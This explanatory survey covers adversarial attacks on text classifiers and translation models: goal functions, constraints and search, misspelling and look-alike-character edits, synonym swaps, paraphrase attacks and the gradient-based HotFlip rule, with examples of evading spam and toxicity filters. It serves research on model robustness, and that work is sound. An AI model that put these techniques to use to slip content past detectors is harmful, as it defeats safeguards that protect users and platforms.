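# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and translation models, and how unified frameworks compare them

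## What an adversarial attack on a text model is

An adversarial attack on a text model is a deliberate change to an input that causes the model to give a wrong answer even though the correct answer has not changed. An attacker might replace a word in a film review with a synonym, misspell a word in a spam message, or alter a number in a sentence to be translated. The model under attack is called the victim model, the edit is the perturbation, and an edited text that causes the error is an adversarial example.

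Spam filters were among the first targets of adversarial attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace adversarial examples against simple spam classifiers back to 2004. Research on attacking neural networks took off in 2013 with image classifiers, and attacks on neural text models followed from about 2017. NIST calls all of these evasion attacks, meaning that the attacker manipulates the model's input without changing the trained model.

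### The tasks and the usual victims

Most text attacks target one of three tasks. In text classification, a model assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a review, or spam or not spam for an email. In textual entailment, the model takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In machine translation, the model outputs a new sentence, so errors are much harder to define.

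For all of these models, software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. A classifier then uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for each label and outputs the most probable one. A misspelling that a human reader barely notices can turn a familiar word into tokens whose vectors carry little of its meaning. The probabilities also shift well before the label changes, so an attacker who can see them can tell whether an edit is helping.

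Early attacks usually targeted LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes tokens in order and carries a running memory from one to the next. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the tokens of a text together. Google trained it on large amounts of general text, and developers train it further on their own task. Both models are now old and small, but BERT is still a common target. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) attacks a BERT classifier of news stories with swaps such as "ultimate frontier" for "final frontier". *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that the classic edits to a single text barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. An attack's success against BERT in 2020 therefore doesn't show that it works on a current model, which has to be tested separately.

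### Why the image definition does not carry over

TextAttack is an open-source toolkit for attacks in natural language processing (NLP). Its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives the standard example from computer vision. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig. Someone then adds faint, carefully computed noise to the photograph. People can't see the difference, but the classifier labels the new image an airliner with very high confidence.

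Adversarial attacks are easy to define for images. A picture is a grid of numbers, so the attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, and a standard distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, measures the size of the change. If the limit on that distance is low enough, nobody can see the change, and the correct label stays the same. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. Any image close enough to a known image of a pig also shows a pig, so no human has to label it again.

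Changes to text are discrete, so they can't be made arbitrarily faint. Even if the only change is from "film" to "films", a reader who compares the two versions can always find it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) notes that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

Small edits are not safe edits, either. Changing "summer" to "winter" touches one word and alters the meaning completely, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and alter nothing. So the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the right answer survived. Distance between vectors has its own problem. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) makes the point that texts with the same meaning need not have nearby features, and that a shifted vector need not correspond to any text that someone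 could write. (The paper shifts vectors anyway, as a cheap approximation during training.)

Researchers instead use a stand-in. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) writes the general form as a proxy distance between the original and edited text that must stay below a threshold ε, without specifying which distance to use. In practice, researchers require either that the edited text look like the original, apart from a few typos, or that it mean the same. The same edited review can be close to its original under one standard and far from it under the other. Both standards have problems. A spellchecker undoes many typos, and checking that two texts mean the same usually requires a second language model, which makes mistakes of its own. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which edits the researchers allowed.

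### The definition in symbols

Morris, Lifland and colleagues give the definition that much of the later work uses. Let F be the victim model and x an input that F handles correctly. The attacker looks for an edited text x′. A goal function G(F, x′) returns true if the model's output on x′ is what the attacker wanted. Constraints C₁ to Cₙ each compare the two texts, and Cᵢ(x, x′) returns true if the edit passes that test. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

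G(F, x′) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) is true for every i from 1 to n.

For a review that F correctly labels positive, the simplest goal function is F(x′) ≠ positive. The constraints might require that at most a tenth of the words change and that a grammar checker find no new errors.

The formula does not include the correct label for x′. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which describes another toolkit, adds the condition that the true label of the edited text must still be y, the true label of the original. That is closer to what everyone means, but no program can check it, because nobody has labelled the edited text. The constraints are used instead, and they can fail to preserve the correct label even when they work exactly as designed. For example, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore"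 keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Gilmer and colleagues use a wider definition, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one written from scratch. Research on text mostly keeps to edits of an existing text because the original has a known right answer, which can still be right for the edited version if the constraints hold.

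### The four parts of an attack

In *TextAttack*, the paper behind the toolkit, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a BERT classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. Swap "perfect" for "spotless" and the output becomes negative, at 100%. The edit comes from TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, which breaks down into four parts like this:

- **Goal function:** the test that decides whether the model's output counts as a success. Here, any label other than positive will do.
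- **Transformation:** the rule that generates candidate edits. TextFooler replaces a word with one of its neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors that somebody has adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
- **Constraints:** the tests that an edited text must pass. TextFooler checks that the two words have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and that a sentence encoder (a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector) rates the two sentences as similar.
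- **Search method:** the procedure that picks which edits to try and combine. TextFooler uses word importance ranking: it measures how far the model's score moves when each word disappears, then edits the most influential words first.

A named attack with a fixed choice for all four is an attack recipe.

The search method usually matters, even though one swap was enough here. If a review has 19 words and each has ten permitted replacements, there are only 190 ways to change a single word. But if every word may either stay or change, there are 11¹⁹ versions, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, which is too many for any attacker to try. This is why *TextAttack* treats an attack as a combinatorial search problem. It also means that a failed attack proves little, since the search may have missed an adversarial example that exists.

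### Access, size of edit, and aim

How much the attacker can learn from the victim model is the most consequential difference between attacks. Zeng and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Type of attack | What the attacker gets from the victim model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's internals, including gradients: how its error would change with a small change to each input number | HotFlip, which swaps characters or words |
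| Score-based | The probability of each label | TextFooler, which swaps synonyms |
| Decision-based | The final label only | SEA, which paraphrases by rule |
| Blind | Nothing | VIPER, which swaps in look-alike characters |

An attacker who sees a model's scores can learn much more from each query than one who sees only its decisions. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 99% to 70%. A score-based attacker learns that the edit helped and builds on it, while a decision-based attacker sees "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. Eight of the fifteen attacks that Zeng and colleagues collected can work from scores, which suits a researcher running the model locally better than an outsider using a service that returns only a decision. Blind attacks need the least access, and researchers are still developing them. *Q-FAKER* (2025) builds adversarial examples without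 querying the victim model and tests them on detectors of spam, toxic language, disinformation and sensitive information.

Security writing often uses broader categories. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none but may be able to send queries, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. In Zeng and colleagues' scheme, gradient-based attacks are white-box and the other three types are black-box. White-box access is a strong assumption, which Vassilev and colleagues defend mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

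Attacks differ in the size of the unit they edit. Character-level attacks swap, insert, delete or replace letters. Word-level attacks mostly replace words with synonyms, though some add or remove them. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the whole text or add a distracting sentence to it.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, express this through the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given label. The untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss for the true label, and the targeted attacker tries to lower the loss for the chosen one. With only two labels, the two aims are the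 same because there is only one wrong answer. With a dozen news topics, it is easier to make the model give a sports story any wrong label than to make it choose "business".

Translation has no such short list of wrong answers, so an untargeted attack tries to make the output as bad as possible by some measure of quality. A targeted attack might try to change every word of the translation or to plant a specific word in it. Roth and colleagues give an English-to-German example in which the attacker wants "22°C" to appear in the output. The model correctly translates the original, a plea for rescue from heat of over 100°F. When 100°F is changed to 102°F, the model translates the plea as one for rescue from 22°C, a mild temperature. The edit also raises the temperature in the correct translation by 2°F, so a tight constraint on meaning would rule it out, but 22°C is wrong for either input.

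### How to count success

Two percentages and a count appear in most papers on text attacks. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Inputs that the model already gets wrong don't enter into it, since there is nothing left to attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right after every successful perturbation has taken effect. The two are linked:

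accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

where clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unedited text. Take a model with 90% clean accuracy and an attack that succeeds 80% of the time. Out of 100 texts the model starts with 90 right, the attack flips 72 of them, and 18 remain. Accuracy under attack is 18%.

A real run in TextAttack's documentation gave similar results. It used DeepWordBug, which makes small character edits, to attack an LSTM that classifies film reviews. Before the attack, the model classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly. The attack flipped 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 correct, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%.

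Both percentages are useful because they can rank models differently. If the same attack succeeds 75% of the time against a second model with 70% clean accuracy, that model looks more robust by success rate than the model with 90% clean accuracy. But its accuracy under attack is 17.5%, which is slightly worse.

An attack's efficiency is usually measured by its number of queries, or calls to the victim model. DeepWordBug needed an average of 32.7 queries per success in the run above. The difference between 30 and 3,000 queries may not matter to a researcher with a local copy of the model, but it can determine whether the attack is possible for an outsider with a limited number of calls.

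### Two reasons to attack a model

People attack text models either to test their security against other attackers or to diagnose what the models have failed to learn. These two purposes call for different constraints.

In security, someone who wants to get spam past a filter needs little more than a message that recipients can understand. Gilmer and colleagues cite a real case in which spammers deliberately misspelled the words that filters associate with spam. Anyone could see those edits, but that didn't matter. Sometimes the audience is even on the attacker's side. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with odd cropping as long as they can watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can detect, and found none. Their examples came largely from images and video, but the argument applies at least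 as strongly to text, because undetectable edits don't exist there.

The text must meet stricter requirements when an attack is used for diagnosis. If the aim is to show that a sentiment model misjudges ordinary English, the edited review must be ordinary English and keep its original sentiment. Otherwise, the model's apparent error may be a reasonable response to garbled or altered text. A diagnostic study might well exclude a toxic comment with three misspellings that gets past a filter, even though it is a real security failure.

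Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that most work on text attacks mixes security with evaluation, explanation and the production of extra training data. They want security research to use security tasks and start from real attackers' goals, and they propose a simple attack based on heuristic rules to simulate them more realistically. *HQA-Attack* (2024) accepts that this may be reasonable for security but argues that such crude examples are of little use for testing a model or improving its training data, where quality matters. These positions are compatible because they concern different uses of attacks. The problem arises when a paper cites spammers as the reason for its attack but tests it on film reviews, under a synonym constraint that spammers would have no reason to follow.

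The purpose also determines how much access to the model the attacker should have. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts defending a particular spam detector against a real adversary, who has no direct access to the model, with measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. An attack on the spam detector should therefore not use gradients, but a test of the vision system would be too easy to pass without them.

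## The edits attacks make to characters, words and sentences

An attack can choose only among the edits that its transformation generates, and many of its typical mistakes start with those edits.

### Misspellings

The simplest transformations misspell a word. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which can swap two neighbouring letters ("Artist" becomes "Artsit"), substitute one ("Arxist"), delete one ("Artst") or insert one ("Articst").

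*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses a slightly different set of five edits. It can turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" or "fo0lish", or replace the whole word with "silly". Inserting a space works because software usually splits English text into words at the spaces. Li and colleagues allow this edit only in words of fewer than six letters, since a longer word might split into two real ones. Their own example, "foolish", has seven letters and so breaks this rule. The attack tries all five edits on a word and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label.

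These edits are meant to leave the text understandable, even though the errors are visible. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, draw on psychological research in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. They therefore edit only inner letters, and they skip very common words and words of fewer than four letters. They swap, delete or insert letters, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

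Swapping two letters to turn "beautiful" into "beuatiful" made a classifier label a glowing film review as negative. When an attacker chose the most damaging single edit in each review, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%. People who read 50 of the successfully attacked reviews judged that 48 had kept their sentiment.

A misspelling can still change the meaning by producing a different word. For example, Pruthi and colleagues' rules allow deleting the "r" from "friend", which gives "fiend". Spellcheckers are a bigger problem for the attacker. Under the same attack, an off-the-shelf spellchecker brought the BERT classifier's accuracy back up to 67.0%, and a word recognizer that Pruthi and colleagues trained on such errors brought it to 75.0%.

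### How tokenization magnifies a typo

Many older models processed whole words using a fixed dictionary. Any word outside the dictionary got the same "unknown" vector, so a single typo in "terrible" effectively removed the word from a review. Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug to exploit this, since there are far more possible misspellings than dictionary entries.

BERT and most later models use subword tokenizers, which can split an unfamiliar word into known pieces. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. This works well for a correctly spelled word such as "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "s", but it can split a typo into unrelated pieces. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives an example sentence in which "natuee", a typo for "nature", becomes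 "nat", "ue" and "e", and "rathee", a typo for "rather", becomes "rat" and "hee". "Nature" is a single token when spelled correctly, and the vectors for the three pieces of "natuee" don't combine into anything like its vector.

Kumar and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in film reviews with characters next to them on the keyboard. With 5% of characters replaced, BERT's F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.79. With 15% replaced, it fell to 0.51, about as good as guessing. BERT scored this low even though they had added the same noise to its training data.

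Some typos do less damage to the tokens. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustnesss", which WordPiece splits into "robust", "ness" and "s", so the first piece still carries the meaning. Other typos can produce a piece that the model has hardly ever seen and has had little chance to learn. Byte-pair encoding, another common method, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols, and it keeps the pieces from the intermediate steps. *LiteToken* (2026) describes how "assembly", normally one token, can become "ass" and "sembly" when someone types "asssembly".

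Pruthi and colleagues found that subword and character models are more vulnerable to typos than whole-word models, even though they can still read part of a misspelled word. The most damaging single edit cut a whole-word model's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6%, and a character model's from 70.3% to 32.6%. A whole-word model reads almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same "unknown" word. A character or subword model gets a different input from each misspelling, so the attacker has many more chances to find one that works.

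An attacker also has more options with some types of edit than with others. Under Pruthi and colleagues' rules, an attacker can make six different swaps or seven different deletions in "beautiful", but about 200 different insertions, since any of 26 letters can go into any of eight gaps. Insertions did the most damage in their tests and swaps the least.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) added random noise to the inputs of nine models that turn sentences into vectors. When they dropped whole words, all nine models got worse at nearly the same rate. When they replaced characters, the models got worse several times as fast, and at quite different rates. At the same corruption rate, replacing characters changed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words. Part of that gap arises because words contain several characters, so corrupting one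 character in ten damages about four in ten five-letter words. But tokenization also seems to contribute, because models that shared a tokenizer differed much less from one another, and a model that read single characters held up well.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *TokSuite*. They trained 14 language models that were identical except for their tokenizers, then asked them easy questions containing realistic errors. With noise such as typos and stray spaces, the models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in other languages. The model that read raw bytes instead of subwords still lost 14% in English, so avoiding subwords doesn't eliminate the problem.

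Larger models are more robust to typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into up to 16 tokens of questions that the models had answered correctly, and the larger models lost less accuracy. Altıntaş and colleagues found a similar but small effect when they varied size alone. Across all kinds of perturbation, models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters lost 26% of their accuracy, and one with 7 billion lost 22%.

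Most of these results concern random or natural errors, but an attacker can choose which words to alter. In *Adv-BERT*, a single typo in a randomly chosen word lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, while a typo in the most influential word lowered it to 69.0%. (Unexpectedly, random placement did more damage with seven or more typos.) A model that handles everyday typos well may still be vulnerable to typos placed by an attacker.

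### Look-alike characters

An attacker can also keep the spelling and change the characters. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, introduced VIPER, which goes through a text and replaces each character, with probability p, by one that looks similar. They compared three ways of finding similar characters:

- **By image:** draw each character as a grid of 24 × 24 pixels and pick one whose grid is close.
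- **By name:** pick a character whose official Unicode description refers to the same letter in the same case. "Latin small letter a with grave" can replace a plain "a".
- **By hand:** use one fixed, accented version of each letter. "Mr. Coffee is a professor" becomes something like "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř".

People have little trouble with such text. Eger and colleagues asked six people to type out the original sentences, and the participants got at least 93% of characters right on average, even when VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%. The attacks reduced the performance of the study's text-processing models by up to 82%.

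Choosing replacement characters by their appearance can turn "h" into "b", which is a different letter. It also alters digits, which readers found especially hard to recover. Choosing replacements by name can swap "i" for the Cyrillic "и", which is described as a small letter i but looks like a backwards N.

Constraints that measure similarity with a sentence encoder can reject look-alike text that people read easily, because the encoder has to process the strange characters too. When Zeng and colleagues ran 15 attacks in their OpenAttack toolkit, VIPER's look-alike text had an average encoder similarity of only 0.22 to the original, the lowest of all.

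These attacks still work on newer tokenizers unless software cleans the text first. In Altıntaş and colleagues' tests, decorative Unicode letters, such as letters inside circles, reduced the models' accuracy by 53% on average, more than any other change. XGLM's accuracy fell by only 11% because its tokenizer converts such letters to plain ones, so XGLM can't represent or produce the decorative versions.

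Zero-width characters come closest to the invisible noise of image attacks, because they take up no space on the screen and a reader sees no change. A program can find them easily, but deleting them all isn't always safe. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* that Persian uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, in ordinary prefixes, suffixes and compound words.

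### Four sources of substitute words

Word-level attacks mostly replace a word with one close in meaning, so they need a source of substitutes. The table compares the four usual sources, using "fast" in the sentence "The bank gave us a fast reply" as the word to replace. The substitutes are illustrations, not the recorded output of any attack.

| Source | Attacks that use it | Possible substitutes for "fast" | Typical error |
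|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | PWWS | quick, firm, fasting | A synonym for the wrong sense of the word |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, TextFooler | swift, rapid | A near-synonym that doesn't suit the context |
| HowNet | SememePSO | quick, hasty | A related word that isn't a synonym |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE | quick, short, slow | A word that fits the sentence but changes its meaning |

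**WordNet** is a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. "Fast" belongs to several sets, including one for speed, one for being firmly fixed and one for going without food. PWWS, which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its synonyms from these sets, but it is hard to know which set applies. When "fast" means quick, checking the part of speech can rule out "fasting", which is a noun, but not "firm", which is also an adjective. Roth and colleagues observe that some attacks add constraints to deal with this, but that the problem often persists.

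**Counter-fitted embeddings** start from ordinary word vectors, which place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. Opposites appear in similar contexts too, since people write about fast and slow trains in much the same way. Li and colleagues found that in word2vec, a popular set of vectors, the nearest neighbour of "worst" was "better". They switched to another set, GloVe, and took each word's five nearest neighbours, which they considered guaranteed to be similar in meaning. Roth and colleagues disagree, arguing that GloVe neighbours may also include opposites such as "east" and "west".

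Counter-fitting deals with this by moving the vectors of known opposites apart. An attack then takes a word's k nearest neighbours, or all neighbours within some distance δ. Alzantot and colleagues' 2018 attack and TextFooler apply both limits. Neighbours in the vector space have been the most popular source of replacement words, and six of the 16 attacks in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack paper use them. But each word still has one vector for all its senses, so "bank" has the same neighbours in a sentence about money as in one about a river.

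**HowNet** describes each sense of a word with sememes, small units of meaning that its compilers chose by hand. SememePSO, an attack Zang and colleagues published in 2020, treats two words as interchangeable if they have a sense with the same sememes. This can offer more substitutes than a list of strict synonyms. But a limited stock of sememes can't record every shade of meaning, so words with the same sememes may differ in important ways. For example, calling a reply "hasty" rather than "fast" also criticizes it.

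**Masked language models**, such as BERT, learn by filling gaps in text. Unlike the other sources, they can take the rest of the sentence into account, but this also causes some of the worst errors.

### Why a masked model can reverse the meaning

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. If an attack hides "fast", the model ranks every word w in its vocabulary by

P(w | The bank gave us a ___ reply).

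The word "fast" does not appear in this expression, because the attack hides the original word. The model estimates only which words are likely in the gap, and "slow", "short" and "negative" all fit there, even though "slow" would contradict the original. The method therefore produces fluent substitutes easily, but nothing built into it favors synonyms.

The search can favor substitutes that reverse a sentence's meaning. In a sentiment task, the attacker usually prefers the substitute that most lowers the probability of the true label. If the masked word is "good" in "The service was good", the best candidate may well be "bad". The classifier then changes its answer because the correct answer has changed, but the attack still counts as a success. BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, check candidates with a sentence encoder to prevent such cases, but two sentences that differ in only one word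 can get a high similarity score even if that word reverses the meaning.

BAE and CLARE can insert words as well as replace them, and CLARE can also merge two neighbouring words. An insertion might be harmless, as in "a very fast reply", or add a new claim, as in "a fast negative reply".

Newer attacks often combine sources of substitutes. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as working across whole sentences, paragraphs and documents, but the edits it describes in detail are word swaps, with substitutes from WordNet or a masked model. Its WordNet routine collects words from all the senses of the target word, which makes wrong-sense substitutes like "firm" and "fasting" more likely.

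On a set of news stories, this attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2% to 6.7% while changing 8.6% of the words. BERT-Attack cut it to 10.6% while changing 15.4%. The new attack's output scored 0.94 for similarity to the original, and BERT-Attack's scored 0.63. The similarity comparison somewhat favours the new attack, which scores higher partly because it is explicitly designed to keep the vectors of the original and edited texts close.

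### Changing the form of a word

Morpheus, which Tan and colleagues published in 2020, changes the inflection of words instead of searching for synonyms. It might turn "She runs a small shop" into "She running a small shop". The edit keeps the word's core meaning and resembles a mistake a learner of English might make. The result is often ungrammatical, so a grammar constraint would reject many of these edits. Others are grammatical but change the meaning of the sentence, as when "He paid" becomes "He pays".

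Small changes to a word's form can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In Altıntaş and colleagues' English tests, models lost an average of 24% of their accuracy under a category of edits that covers inflections, contractions and derived words, compared with 15% under typos and similar noise. Derived words are also more likely to change a text's meaning. Roth and colleagues illustrate edits to parts of words by changing "fantastic" to "fantastical" in a film review, but a reader could take "fantastical" to mean strange or unreal, which isn't obviously praise.

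### Rewriting whole sentences

The oldest sentence-level method in this literature adds text without changing the original. In 2017, Jia and Liang tested question-answering models by appending a distracting sentence to the passage each question was about. For example, if a passage says that a town's bridge opened in 1932 and the question is when the bridge opened, the attacker might add "The tunnel in the next town opened in 1947." The correct answer is still 1932, but a model that matches words too loosely may answer 1947. The attacker has to make sure that the new sentence is irrelevant to the question. If it said "the bridge in the next town" and the question didn't name the town, 1947 would become a reasonable answer.

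Two attacks from 2018 rewrite sentences. SEA, by Ribeiro and colleagues, applies general rules, such as replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun, so "What colour is the car?" becomes "Which colour is the car?" SCPN, by Iyyer and colleagues, uses a neural network to paraphrase a sentence in a given grammatical structure. For example, "The bank replied quickly when we wrote" might become "When we wrote, the bank replied quickly." If the sentence doesn't suit the structure, the network may drop content or add content that wasn't in the original.

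The attack by Zhao and colleagues edits a sentence indirectly. An encoder turns the sentence into a vector in a latent space, a space of vectors that a second network, the decoder, can turn into sentences. The attacker moves the vector slightly and has the decoder write out the result. This adapts the idea of a small change from images to text. But a small step in the latent space can produce a sentence about something else, so "The bank gave us a fast reply" might become "The bank gave us a new card."

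Zeng and colleagues ran all three rewriting attacks against a BERT sentiment classifier. SEA fooled the classifier only 12% of the time, but its output had an average similarity of 0.90 to the original. SCPN succeeded 68% of the time with a similarity of 0.56. Zhao and colleagues' latent-space method succeeded 41% of the time with a similarity of 0.26, and its sentences contained the most grammatical errors. The similarity score is more reliable here than it was for VIPER, because these attacks write in ordinary characters. Some of SCPN's successes, and probably many of the latent-space method's, therefore seem to have come from sentences that no longer meant the same thing as the originals.

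More recent attacks use pretrained language models to generate paraphrases. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) built two such attacks for Bangla (Bengali). One uses a version of the Bangla language model BanglaT5 that its developers trained to paraphrase. The other uses back-translation, in which one model translates the sentence into English and another translates it back, usually with different words and a different structure. Sometimes the sentence comes back unchanged and can't be used as an attack.

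The more serious failure is a fluent sentence with a new meaning. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, the attack rewrote a short complaint that something is completely gone as, roughly, "It's completely fine." The classifier's output changed from negative to positive, which counted as a success, although Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase altered the meaning. General-purpose language models make this kind of rewriting easier, since an attacker can ask for a version with a different tone or structure. The fluency of their output is not evidence that it keeps the original meaning.

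### Languages without the English resources

Most of these transformations depend on resources such as WordNet, large paraphrase collections and good sentence encoders, which are abundant in English but scarce in many other languages. Bangla has more than 230 million speakers, but Ahmed and colleagues describe its lexical databases as still limited. Attackers can't just translate the English resources, because languages differ in their scripts, word forms and even what counts as a unit of text.

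Tibetan is a good example. Its script marks the boundaries between syllables but not between words, so the syllable is the natural unit to edit. Cao and colleagues describe three attacks that they developed for it over several years:

- TSAttacker (2023) replaces a syllable with one that has a similar vector, much as English attacks do with words.
- TSTricker (2024) gets substitutes from two masked language models, one that works with syllables and one that works with words.
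- TSCheater (2025) replaces a syllable with one that looks similar, using a database of look-alikes that the researchers built themselves.

TSCheater exploits visual similarities in Tibetan script, which offers more opportunities for this than English does. Many pairs of Tibetan letters are easy to confuse, and they produce whole syllables that look alike.

The first two methods probably share the weaknesses of their English counterparts, and Cao and colleagues report that automated attacks often produced invalid or ambiguous Tibetan text. To build a test set, they discarded any text in which the number of edits exceeded a tenth of its length. Three people then rated from 1 to 5 how close each remaining text was to the original in appearance or meaning, and the researchers kept only the texts that all three rated 4 or higher. Human rating takes far more work than an automatic constraint,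 but there may be no good substitute for a language without a dependable sentence encoder.

For Bangla, Ahmed and colleagues relied on an automatic check that required a similarity of at least 0.7, measured with the multilingual sentence encoder LaBSE. They warn that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short Bangla texts, and they had no human readers check the results.

Their third attack works at the word level. It hides an influential word and fills the gap with XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model trained on 100 languages. As in English, the replacement can change the meaning of the text. In one example, a sentence about young Bangladeshis studying abroad became one about them studying here. The attack succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts against a single undefended classifier, but on only 0.2% against five models that had trained on adversarial examples.

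Ahmed and colleagues also ran two attacks designed for English against the same five trained models. BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time and TextFooler 32.1%, compared with 21.5% for back-translation and 15.3% for paraphrasing. Word swaps designed for English can change the answers of Bangla classifiers. Without human readers, though, it's impossible to tell how many of BAE's successes were classifier errors and how many were correct responses to a sentence whose meaning had changed.

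Character edits need adapting too. Altıntaş and colleagues had native speakers write realistic errors for each language. For Turkish, they imitated someone typing on an English keyboard, so that "ş" becomes "s". For Farsi, they added or removed vowel marks, which are optional, so both versions are correct. Changes to such marks and accents reduced the models' accuracy by 44% on average, about three times as much as typos and similar noise did in English. A test that only applied DeepWordBug's four edits to Farsi would miss this weakness.

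## Attacks that use the model's gradients

A text can have thousands of possible edits. An attacker who can only query the model has to test them one at a time, but an attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every edit at once.

### What a gradient shows

Suppose a word in a film review has the vector (1, 0), though real word vectors usually have hundreds of entries. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector also has two entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of the vector rises. If the gradient is (0.5, −1), raising the vector's first entry by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. An untargeted attacker wants a higher loss for the true label, so they would raise the first entry and lower the second.

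Gradients take little computation. A forward pass runs the text through the model to get the output and the loss. A backward pass then produces the gradient for every word in the text.

With an image, the attacker could take a small step in the right direction, since slightly altered pixels still make a picture. In the review, a small step might lead from (1, 0) to (1.005, −0.01), which is almost certainly not the vector of any word. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, warn that following the gradient can lead to a solution in the vector space that is far from any valid text. Rounding to the nearest real word doesn't help much, because after a small step that is usually the word the attacker started with, and after a large step it may lie in quite a different direction from the gradient.

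### The HotFlip rule

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to compare real replacements instead of following it. Let e be the vector of the current word, e′ the vector of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss L at e. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate, gives

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

so the estimated change in loss from the swap is (e′ − e) · g. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker computes this score for every position in the text and every candidate, then makes the swap with the highest score. With the vector and gradient above, two candidates would score as follows:

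| Candidate | New vector minus old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1 × 0.5) + (−1 × −1) = 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −0.5 |

The attacker picks the first candidate. A targeted attacker would use the loss for the chosen wrong label and look for the lowest score.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly applied the rule to single characters. Testing every one-character change to a 200-character text with a 96-character alphabet would take 19,000 calls to the model, whereas HotFlip needs one forward and one backward pass. It combines several changes using beam search, which keeps a few of the best partly edited texts at each step and recalculates the gradient for each. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of character swaps, because the later letters in the word shift.

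The attack had a success rate of 98.16% against a character-level classifier of news stories. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the classifier's label from world news (57% probability) to science and technology (95%). In a separate run, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People still understood the altered stories, since their median accuracy at labelling them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

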